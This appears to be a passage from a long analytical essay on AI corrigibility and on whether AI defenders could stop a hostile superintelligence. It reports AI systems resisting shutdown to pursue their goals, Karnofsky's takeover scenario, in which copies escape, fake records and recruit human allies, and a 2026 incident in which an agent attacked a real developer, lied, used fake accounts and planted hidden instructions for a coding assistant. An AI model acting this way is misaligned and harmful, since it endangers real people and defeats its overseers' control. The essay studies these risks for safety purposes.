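Developers might try to keep a machine deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. The paper shows that a machine with too much uncertainty is less useful to the person it serves, and that this loss grows as the machine has more actions to choose from.

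### Deference that runs out

A superintelligence would probably become more certain of what people want as it learned more, and people's judgement would look worse compared with its own. In the off-switch game, both changes reduce its incentive to defer.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into an objection to the whole approach. Suppose an AI system thinks that one of three goals is the right one, and that people know which. It starts on the first goal, sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, and infers that the first goal is wrong. If its only other choice were to compromise between the remaining two, it might prefer to shut down and let people pursue the right one. But it could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal better than they could.

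Once a system has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. Worse, a system that foresees this point has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted the same limitation in their model, where the person's decision is the machine's only source of information.

The attic example shows how little it might take for a robot to stop deferring. If the owner is right 90% of the time and the robot thinks the papers are 60% likely to be junk, waiting for her is worth 4.6. If the robot could instead disable its switch, read her correspondence until its own judgement was right 99% of the time, and then decide, that would be worth 5.86. It would do this unless losing the switch and her privacy harmed the owner by more than the difference, 1.26.

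One answer is that this may be harmless. If the robot learns what its owner wants, it will do it, and she loses little when it stops asking. The objection matters most when the robot's way of learning is faulty. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI system that people think they have programmed to satisfy their preferences. It plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. It might listen to corrections about the colour, but its doubts would give it no reason to listen to anyone who didn't want paperclips.

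In an example from Soares and colleagues, programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The system would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people.

Developers also cannot easily preserve deference by making the system believe that it can never learn the right goal. Arbital points out that the system defers only because it thinks people's behaviour fits the right goal. If it thinks that, it can learn the goal by watching them.

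This kind of deference is least reliable when developers have specified the wrong way of learning, because they will then need to correct a system that has become confident in its mistake. If the way of learning does lead to what people really want, it may not matter much that deference fades.

### An agent that doesn't mind when it stops

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a fix that doesn't depend on the machine's uncertainty. Thornley would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer making ten paperclips in a day to making five in a day, but it would have no preference between a one-day run and a two-day run, however many paperclips each produced.

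Lacking a preference between the two runs differs from liking them equally. Someone who likes two things equally will prefer whichever one is slightly improved. Thornley's agent would still have no preference if the longer run produced one more paperclip. Its preferences are incomplete, and in *The Shutdown Problem* he called an earlier version of the idea the Incomplete Preferences Proposal.

Thornley expects that a competent agent of this kind won't give anything up to change how long it runs. He compares it to a customer at an ice cream shop where the spin of a wheel decides which free flavour she gets. If she has no preference among the flavours, she won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel.

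Suppose developers have failed to give an agent good goals, and it cares only about paperclips. People want to shut it down. Resisting would mean giving up one paperclip, but would make the agent much more likely to run for a second period. The table shows how many paperclips it would make in total, and how likely each outcome is.

| | Shutdown after one period | Shutdown after two periods |
|---|---|---|
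| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |

An ordinary maximiser expects 1.2 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 1.8 if it resists, so it resists. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip for either length, so the agent allows it.

The agent could still be useful. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Thornley adds a rule that the agent sums the results for every length of run, ignoring how likely each length is. Across a short run and a long one, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

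Thornley discusses several cases in which his agent might still block shutdown. It might build a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the best site. He thinks people could prevent this by having several ways to shut the agent down. The agent might also build new agents that resist shutdown. He replies that the easiest way for it to build a new agent is to copy itself, and the copies would be as willing to shut down as the original.

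The case is harder if the agent would take successful resistance as a sign of its own power, because it might then expect to make 10 paperclips in the second period rather than 2. Allowing shutdown still yields more paperclips if the run is short, by 1 to 0, but resisting yields more if it is long, by 10 to 3. If every paperclip counts the same, the rule that made the agent willing to invest now favours resisting, by 10 to 4.

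Thornley answers that succeeding with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist as weakly as it could. In his example, weak resistance cuts the chance of an early shutdown by only one in ten thousand. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary agents, but a superintelligence might not need much effort to succeed.

Researchers also disagree about whether incomplete preferences would last. Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with such preferences will tend to make advance commitments or change themselves in ways that fill the gaps. Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, denies their claim that the gaps lead agents to follow strictly dominated strategies, meaning plans worse than another available plan. If he is right, the agents would have less reason to close the gaps. But Thornley's proposal addresses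 only shutdown, so even if the gaps last, an agent that didn't mind when it stopped could still deceive people to get more paperclips while it ran.

### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI each describe in writing how they want their models to behave and train them towards that description, rather than giving them a formula of this kind.

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to put safety first, which mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems during the present period. Claude should put this above its own ethical judgement. It may object to an instruction, and may refuse to help with something seriously wrong even if Anthropic asks. But it may not lie to its principals, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. If it has strong evidence that someone has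 stolen it, for instance, it should stop helping and stay passive.

This is close to the pharmacist's position. Anthropic also wants Claude's priority on safety not to depend on doubts about its own judgement. This matters because, as the off-switch game shows, deference based on doubt weakens as confidence grows. Anthropic can't yet show that training produces such a commitment, or that it would survive in a much more capable model.

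The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rely more on ranks of authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the businesses that build on its models, then those of users. A model should take its goals only from these instructions and must not adopt others, such as preserving itself, avoiding shutdown, gathering resources or enforcing law or morality. If a user seems to be making a mistake, the model should point this out and then respect the user's decision, unless a higher rule forbids it to help. OpenAI wants a model to consider the good of humanity when interpreting its rules, but not to set out to benefit humanity unless someone asks it to.

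The two companies therefore handle mistaken principals differently, though neither wants a model to take control because it thinks it knows better. Anthropic gives Claude more room to refuse on grounds of conscience, but limits what it may do beyond refusing. OpenAI wants more of its models' refusals to come from rules people have already written.

A company can ask an AI for deference without getting it. Suppose a developer tests a new agent by telling it to repair one program, and the agent sometimes edits other programs it has no permission to touch. That is a failure of deference even if the agent never resists shutdown, because the limits of its authority are for its principals to decide. But if the developer can still stop and retrain the agent without resistance, it may still be corrigible in the narrow sense.

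### Compliance instead of good values

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that developers should aim for "robust reasonable compliance" rather than for a machine that loves humanity. He thinks an AI system should follow its written specification to the letter when the text is clear, and otherwise follow its spirit as ordinary people would understand it. It should keep doing so even when somebody feeds it misleading input.

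Barak would have the system decide what is reasonable by imagining what a jury would say. He prefers this to asking experts in ethics, and says he has seen no sign at Harvard that philosophers are better than computer scientists at matters of morality. The logician Kurt Gödel claimed to have found a contradiction in the US Constitution that would permit a dictatorship. Barak wants an AI system that could find such a loophole but would be reasonable enough not to use it.

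He compares such systems to doctors and lawyers, whom people trust partly because they follow a professional code even when they think breaking it would serve the greater good. Likewise, an AI system should turn to higher values only where its specification has gaps or is ambiguous.

Barak accepts that compliance has a downside. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. A compliant AI system in his place would have followed its orders. There would also be no AI equivalent of John Brown, who took up arms against American slavery when most people did not share his view of it. Barak still prefers that people write the rules and decide when to break them.

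Barak's proposal settles what a system should do when its values conflict with a clear instruction. It is less helpful when the specification itself is bad, and Barak grants that somebody could write a specification for causing maximum harm. He also says that nobody yet knows how to make compliance robust. His standard of reasonableness is also weaker when applied to a superintelligence, because a jury has to understand a case to judge it, and jurors might not understand what a superintelligence did.

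### Ants as principals

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what deference could mean when the principals understand almost nothing. He imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and tells the story in seven short memoirs by the humans. In each, he assumes the ants got the kind of alignment they were aiming for and asks whether they should be pleased.

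In the first memoir, the humans do only jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They never develop science, so they can't help when a disease makes the colonies collapse. In the second memoir, the humans can act more freely and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to have more to kill. The ants couldn't have forbidden this beforehand, because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

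The next three memoirs add restrictions that resemble real proposals for AI safety. In one, the humans may study the world but must help the ants in the same ways as before. In another, they may only give the ants information, but they can't explain infectious disease to ants. In the third, they may act on what they know, but only in ways that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but aren't allowed to use an antifungal treatment, and many colonies still die.

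The humans have much more freedom in the last two memoirs. In one, they may do anything that leaves the ant hill unchanged, so they fill other planets with laboratories devoted to protecting the ants. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences debates what ants would want if they understood physics, and has decided that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

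Barak's jury would do badly here because twelve ants have no view about antifungals for the humans to respect. To save the colonies, the humans have to go beyond what ants understand and make the decisions themselves, and the Council's theories about ants don't change that. Conitzer doubts that there is even a fact about what the ants would want if they understood physics, since an ant that did would be a very different creature.

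The comparison underrates people. A person can know that she doesn't understand something, ask about the risks and say no. Patients consent to operations they couldn't perform or even follow. People could tell a superintelligence to do nothing irreversible without permission, and telling it to stop would be simple however complicated its actions were. But a patient's consent depends on the surgeon being honest about the risks. A superintelligence could obey every refusal and still decide most things itself by choosing which risks to mention.

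Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have weaker systems in mind. Such a system might, for instance, surpass people only in speed or in engineering, or understand each subject about as well as a gifted specialist could after a lifetime of study. People could still judge what it proposed, at least with time and help. Deference keeps its ordinary meaning for such systems, which helps premise 4 if a defending AI does not need to be a superintelligence to do its job.

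## Whether people could stop a hostile superintelligence, with and without AI help

A system that won't defer to humans is a disaster only if nobody can stop it. Premise 2 is that people couldn't stop such a system alone, and premise 3 is that other AI systems could. Both premises are about relative power, so much depends on how many AI systems there are, what they control and whom they would help.

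### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, defends premise 2 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He leaves aside why AI systems might want to do this and asks whether they would succeed if AI systems around the world worked together to overthrow humanity.

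Bostrom and others had argued that a superintelligence would win through abilities no person has, such as designing cheap weapons that could overpower any army. Karnofsky argues that even a system limited to what a skilled person could do remotely from a computer could win, because there would be so many copies of it.

Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computing power that trained the first human-level system could run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimates how many, using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assuming that such a system arrives around 2036.

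- Training the system takes about 10³⁰ calculations.
- Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ calculations per second.
- The computing power used in training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
- A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of work.

The company could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and they could look for ways to run more copies on the same computers. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

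Karnofsky's estimate of the number of copies divides one very uncertain number by another. Cotra's central estimate of the computing power needed to run a copy is about ten times higher than the figure Karnofsky uses, and changing that figure alone would lower his estimate to 30 million copies. But her central estimates also assume a much larger training run, and Karnofsky says that using them throughout would give more copies than he estimated. Even 30 million would be over a hundred times the number of people who work at Google.

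Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for hostile AI systems by switching off the servers they run on. If everyone realised what was happening, people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. So he expects the systems to behave well while their numbers grow and they look for somewhere safe to run.

The AI systems might recruit human allies through blackmail, deception or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make it hard for the authorities to notice anything wrong. Or the systems might find security holes in their own company's servers and fake the records to make it look as if they were working hard on the company's business. A fairly small site could house a huge number of copies, which could make money, develop weapons and break into other people's computers.

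Keeping human-level AI rare might not help much. A single system could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, find some human allies and start renting more servers. From outside, this might look like a few people running a trading firm. The system would also have little competition for computing power, because people would have left most of it available.

Karnofsky calls these scenarios speculative and puts no probabilities on them. He uses them to argue that people shouldn't count on any particular method of stopping such a population, including shutting down its servers. His argument is convincing for systems that have already spread across the economy, but weaker for a system that is still in one data centre under close watch, because that system would first have to escape.

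His argument is also limited by its starting assumption that AI systems everywhere coordinate, including most of those that people are trying to use for help. This doesn't weaken his case for premise 2, which is about people without AI help, but it means he assumes premise 3 is false rather than arguing against it.

### The lesson from North Korea

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, which seems to contradict Karnofsky's claim. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs and probably chemical and biological weapons too. Two hundred years ago, a country with that arsenal might have ruled the world. Today North Korea is poor and isolated, because other countries are far stronger. Barak concludes that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to others, not its absolute power.

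He applies this to AI by treating intelligence, roughly, as an amount of computing power. Some of it goes to attackers, some to defenders and the rest to ordinary business. He thinks people can stay safe as long as the defenders have sufficiently more computing power than the attackers.

How much computing power the defenders need depends on the offence–defence balance. Suppose a hostile system controls 1% of the world's computing power. If it takes five units of defence to cancel one unit of attack, the defenders need 5% of the world's computing power, which they could probably get. If it takes 200 units, they need twice as much as exists.

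Barak gives several reasons to expect a manageable ratio. Intelligence helps defenders as well as attackers. Very large attacks may also be disproportionately hard, since killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. In successful surprise attacks such as Pearl Harbor and 9/11, more intelligence would often have helped the defenders more than the attackers. He also suspects that smarter attackers would have called off many of these attacks, because the results rarely served their aims. This last point is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because an attack might actually serve its aims.

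His claim depends on demanding assumptions. There must be more than one superintelligence, because he agrees that people would be doomed if there were only one and it wanted to destroy them. The well-behaved systems must also dominate the hostile ones. In a reply to a reader, he compares the gap he has in mind to that between the United States and North Korea, rather than the United States and Russia. He therefore wants developers to always spend a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power on safety, instead of planning to turn to it later. Finally, the defenders must do what people tell them to do, which is premise 4.

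So Barak doesn't really deny premise 2. In his account, people survive because other superintelligences protect them. He and Karnofsky could both be right, and they differ on whether most of the world's computing power would still be used to defend people.

North Korea may be a misleading comparison. It can't take over South Korea's army by breaking into a computer, but a hostile AI system that broke into a data centre could run copies of itself there, taking computing power from others. A commenter on Barak's essay makes a similar objection, that the most powerful system could copy itself until it held most of the computing power. A defender that starts with a large lead in computing power would have to protect that lead as well as everything else.

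Another reader objects that defenders would have to stop many different threats in a short time, and succeed against every one. Superintelligent systems might produce a century's worth of new technology in five years, including several very lethal inventions. If defenders had a 95% chance of coping with each of ten such inventions, their chance of coping with all ten would be about 60%.

Barak expects well-behaved systems to discover dangerous technologies first, which would give people time to prepare. The reader doubts that this would always be enough time. Deflecting an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825 would have been possible in principle, but nobody alive then could have learned how within a few years.

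### A student, a maintainer and an agent

In July 2026, two people stopped a real attack by an AI agent, one of them with some help from AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where an agent had to complete a hacking challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

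The most serious ones came from an agent that had mistaken a stranger for part of the test. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent found an internet domain in its test environment's records and later saw the same domain in a real developer's email address. It concluded that infecting this developer's software would get it into the target system.

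The developer maintained myNetwork, a free program for scanning networks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent used an invented name to propose a code change that contained hidden malware.

Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, noticed the malware while looking for projects to improve his CV, and posted a warning. The agent insisted that the code was harmless and edited it to hide what it had done. It also set up a second account in the name of a German engineer, which it used to claim that he had reviewed the change and to urge the maintainer to accept it.

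According to Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, Demir wondered whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him check it, and concluded that he had been right. The maintainer refused the change for security reasons.

The agent had also sent the maintainer and another developer emails with malicious downloads, and hidden instructions in a post about another of the maintainer's projects in an attempt to manipulate the maintainer's AI coding assistant. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

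The case shows that people aren't helpless against today's agents, even when an agent lies to them persistently. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Demir came across the malware only because he wanted an internship. If one agent had approached ten thousand maintainers instead of a couple of developers, most of them would not have had someone like him to find the malware.

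This case also partly supports premise 3, because he used Claude to check the work of another Anthropic model, and Claude answered honestly. That is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether people could rely on such help against a more capable system.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by putting the model into simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were only part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. This could make defence harder, because someone who monitors an agent by reading its reasoning may find a plausible excuse instead of a warning.

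### What defending AI does now

AI systems used for defense already detect intrusions, investigate attacks, and find and fix flaws in software. Bomey and Sabin report that Microsoft, Cisco, Google and CrowdStrike have introduced AI models for security work. They note that some security teams are too overwhelmed to adopt new tools quickly.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. The attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. AI also helps with investigations, including the one after the Hugging Face break-in. AISI used both automated scanning and human experts to search the records of its 122 runs.

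Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to Anthropic's strongest cyber models so that they can repair their software before attackers have similar models. It began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. Within about a month, they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

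Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which make their code public and often depend on volunteers. The table shows Anthropic's progress on the most serious flaws as of 22 May.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| The model thought it had found | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Turned out to be as severe as the model thought | 1,094 |
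| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

When the model reported a flaw, the flaw was real about nine times in ten, but the model was right less often about how serious it was. The biggest drop-offs came later, when people had to check the flaws, report them and write patches. The 530 reports include some unchecked flaws, because certain maintainers asked to see them at once. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

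Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found the low number of patches odd, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing the details.

The gap between flaws reported and flaws fixed hasn't closed with time. According to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), the company had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all severities by 2 November and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed, out of 37,966 that Anthropic had reported. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded only 15 more fixes. The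 maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

Both counts suggest that, with AI, finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that on 10 November Anthropic released a model that it says is even better at finding them. Finding more flaws won't help a volunteer who already has a long queue of them to fix.

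Companies using a Claude tool that suggests repairs patched over 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than patching volunteer-maintained software mainly because the companies didn't have to wait for a volunteer to receive and act on a report. By June, many Glasswing partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release.

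Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, in areas such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also promised to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to getting them fixed. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. The public version of its GPT-6 Astra model refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said in September that it planned to use Daybreak to widen access and loosen those restrictions.

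Early access to a new model gives defenders a lead over criminals and rival states, but not over the model itself. If a company's newest model were hostile, it would have its abilities before any of the company's partners could use them for defence.

### The arithmetic of attack and defence

Suppose a hostile system keeps trying to break into a hospital's network, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If better defences cut the chance per attempt to 0.01%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts falls to about 10%.

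But the attacker can make 10,000 attempts instead, which brings its chance of success back to 63%. If each attempt costs $10, the extra 9,000 attempts cost $90,000. If the hospital's improvement cost $900,000, the hospital spends ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends, and it needs to be much richer than the attacker to keep up. If the improvement cost $9,000, the attacker has to outspend the hospital ten to one.

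Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, doubts that defenders can rely on having more resources than attackers, an advantage some people say they may have. According to Egan's *Godfather of AI*, Hinton said at a conference in August 2026 that a defender has to succeed every time because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

He is right when failed attempts do the attacker almost no harm and a single success does permanent harm. But a failed attempt can expose the attacker, which is why Barak thinks detection matters more than prevention. An attacker has to get past a barrier only once, but has to avoid detection every time. Barak quotes a former colleague, Butler Lampson, who used to say that burglars stay away because of the alarm, not the lock.

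If each failed attempt on the hospital with its original defences had a 1% chance of exposing the attacker and ending the attack for good, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding would fall from 63% to about 9%, and would not rise above that however many attempts it planned. It is a large assumption that exposure would end the attack for good. This fits a single agent like the one AISI shut down within an hour, but not the population Karnofsky describes, which would lose one site and carry on from the others.

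The assumption that attempts are independent also matters. A thousand copies of the same model may all fail for the same reason, which helps the defender. But one flaw in widely used software can let an attacker into many systems at once. Mythos Preview found such a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices, and built an attack that would have let someone run a convincing fake of a bank's website. Developers have since patched the flaw, and a single patch can also protect many devices.

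### When more spending helps the defender

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment can help attackers at first but help defenders past a certain point. One of their examples was the search for software flaws.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately with equally good tools, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender misses. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker finds 10, of which the defender has probably fixed one, leaving nine. If each finds half, the attacker has about 25 left. But if each finds 90%, the attacker again has about nine left, because the defender has fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds.

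The results are very different if the defender fixes only one in eight of the flaws it finds, roughly the rate on Anthropic's dashboard.

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes one in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 87 |

In the last column, better tools on both sides only make things worse for the defender. In this simple model, things turn in the defender's favour only if it fixes more than half of what it finds.

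A head start also helps little if the defender fixes few of the flaws it finds. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and early access lets the defender find 90 of them while the attacker can still find only 10. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker is left with about one usable flaw, but if it fixes only one in eight, the attacker still has about nine.

Real software is in some ways safer than this table suggests. Anthropic prioritizes the most serious flaws, maintainers may fix some flaws without announcing it, and many of the remaining flaws may be hard to exploit. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers were known to have used only two. So slow repairs haven't yet led to a wave of attacks through these flaws, but they might if attackers get equally good models before defenders catch up.

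The evidence from 2026 therefore supports premise 3 only conditionally. AI defenders can find flaws faster than any human team could, and an organisation like Mozilla, which can repair its own code quickly, may well end up safer. For software that depends on volunteers, people still have to either speed up the repairs or let AI systems make them with less human checking, which would require much more trust in those systems.

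### Biology and persuasion

Software is probably a favourable case for defenders, because a developer can write one patch, test it in a day and send it to millions of computers overnight. Nobody can protect people from a new pathogen that quickly. Western regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses. A cleverer defender could design a vaccine faster, but people would still have to make, ship and inject it while the pathogen copied itself.

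An attacker using biology also faces slow steps, because it has to make a pathogen and get it to work outside a computer. But it can take those steps in secret, before the defender knows about the threat. Barak's critic mentions mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. Even if a defence against them is possible, it might arrive too late.

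Barak answers that governments can act forcefully in an emergency, as they did when they restricted people's movements during the pandemic. Some protections, such as good air filters, also work against a pathogen nobody has identified. But people have to buy and install the filters beforehand, which depends more on money and politics than on intelligence.

Persuasion is different again because it exploits flaws in people's judgement, which can't be patched like software. Karnofsky's scenario needs only a few willing people who can rent a server. If one person in 10,000 would agree to help, a system that asked 50,000 people would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one helper. Most of the others might report the request, so detection helps here too, but the system could start with a job offer that looks too innocent to report.

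Two accounts told Demir he was wrong, but he could run the code and see what it did. Most targets of persuasion can't do this. A person can't run a test to check a promise of future good treatment, or an argument that some other AI system is the real danger. If she asked a defending AI for advice, she would hear conflicting claims from two systems that both argue better than she does, and she would have to decide which one to believe.

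## Whether a defending AI could itself be trusted

Someone who believed the defending AI in that dispute could still be mistaken. If it can outwit a superintelligence, it can presumably outwit her too, so she needs a reason to think it works for people. Premise 4 is that it does, and the best-known objection to this premise is that the plan is circular.

### The circularity objection

Suppose a company worries that the superintelligence it is building will turn on people, and its engineers suggest building a second one as a guard. If the engineers know how to make a superintelligence trustworthy, they can make the first one trustworthy and skip the guard. If they don't, the guard might turn on people too.

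Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, are among those who raise this objection. In *The Problem* (2024), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. If they are right, a defender built with those methods would make things worse, and they look to governments for a remedy instead. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also wrote a book on the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the book's *Resources for Chapter 11*, the chapter titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science" discusses whether people can "just direct AI to solve the problem".

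The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants people to build defensive AI but accepts part of the objection. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn against asking an untrusted agent to help design a safe superintelligence. The agent might fool the designers, for example by writing code with a back door that they couldn't find.

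The objection assumes that the same people build both systems, and that only a superintelligence can guard against a superintelligence. It also assumes that people must learn how to make a superintelligence trustworthy before any AI can help them. Each assumption can be challenged, though none of the challenges works in every case.

### Systems that other people build

A careful developer might know how to make a superintelligence trustworthy and still need to defend against one from a developer who didn't try, just as a driver who never drinks still wears a seat belt because other drivers do drink.

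Bengio and colleagues write that some people might build a dangerous system because competitors pressure them to cut corners, others because they accept the risk for money or power, and a few because they would be glad to see superintelligent machines replace humanity. Treaties and regulations can make such a system less likely but can't rule it out, so the researchers think a safe superintelligent agent may be necessary to defend people against a rogue one. Bengio had already proposed in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) that an international network of laboratories research safe and defensive AI.

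This answers the objection only if developers fail for different reasons. Suppose ten developers each build a superintelligence, and each has a 90% chance of making it trustworthy. If their failures are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one system is hostile. But on average nine of the ten would be trustworthy and could defend people.

Now suppose all ten rely on the same training method, which has a 90% chance of working. The chance of a hostile system falls to 10%, but if one system is hostile then all ten are, and people have no defender. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in effect makes this kind of claim, because it blames the whole field's methods rather than one company's carelessness. Real developers' methods are probably neither fully independent nor identical. Developers hire one another's staff and train on much of the same text, and when Järviniemi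 and colleagues examined Mythos 5's attacks on real people, they found similar faults in other companies' models.

The careful developer also has to keep up with careless rivals, who can use the time and computing power that testing takes to make their systems more capable. A government that builds a defender because it doesn't trust its neighbour gives the neighbour a reason to build one too, since the neighbour can't easily tell whom the defender would obey. Both might then hurry and become less careful.

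### Defenders that are weaker or narrower

A defending AI might be much less dangerous than the system it guards against. Bengio and colleagues list some ways to limit a system, such as confining its knowledge to one field, restricting what it can do, or making it unable to plan far ahead. For example, a program that only screened orders for synthetic DNA could be better at it than any person and would still have no means of seizing power.

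But a superintelligence blocked by a good DNA screen could try another route. People would have to anticipate every route it might take and have a narrow defender ready for each.

Bengio's main proposal, Scientist AI, would keep the broad knowledge and leave out the goals. He and his co-authors divide agency into intelligence, the means to affect the world, and the pursuit of goals, and they want a system with a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two. They think such a machine could understand the world without trying to change it, just as a weather forecaster can predict a storm without wanting one.

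Scientist AI would have two main parts. One would propose theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Suppose a construction company announces that its bridge is safe. An ordinary language model learns to write sentences like the announcement. Scientist AI would record only that the company said so, and would leave open whether the bridge is safe, since the company might have made the announcement to avoid a lawsuit.

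Several other features should keep the system from developing goals. Developers would never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer, so training would give it no reason to sway anyone. It would keep no memory between questions, which would make a long plan hard to carry out. People could also ask for a forecast on the assumption that nobody would act on it. This matters when a forecast can cause what it predicts, as when a prediction that a bank will fail starts a run on the bank.

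### How Scientist AI would judge an action

Scientist AI could act as a guardrail, a check that another system's actions must pass before they take effect.

1. An agent proposes an action and waits.
2. Scientist AI works out the plausible ways to read the safety rule that applies.
3. It estimates the probability that the action would break the rule on at least one of those readings.
4. If the probability is above a threshold that people have set, the guardrail blocks the action.

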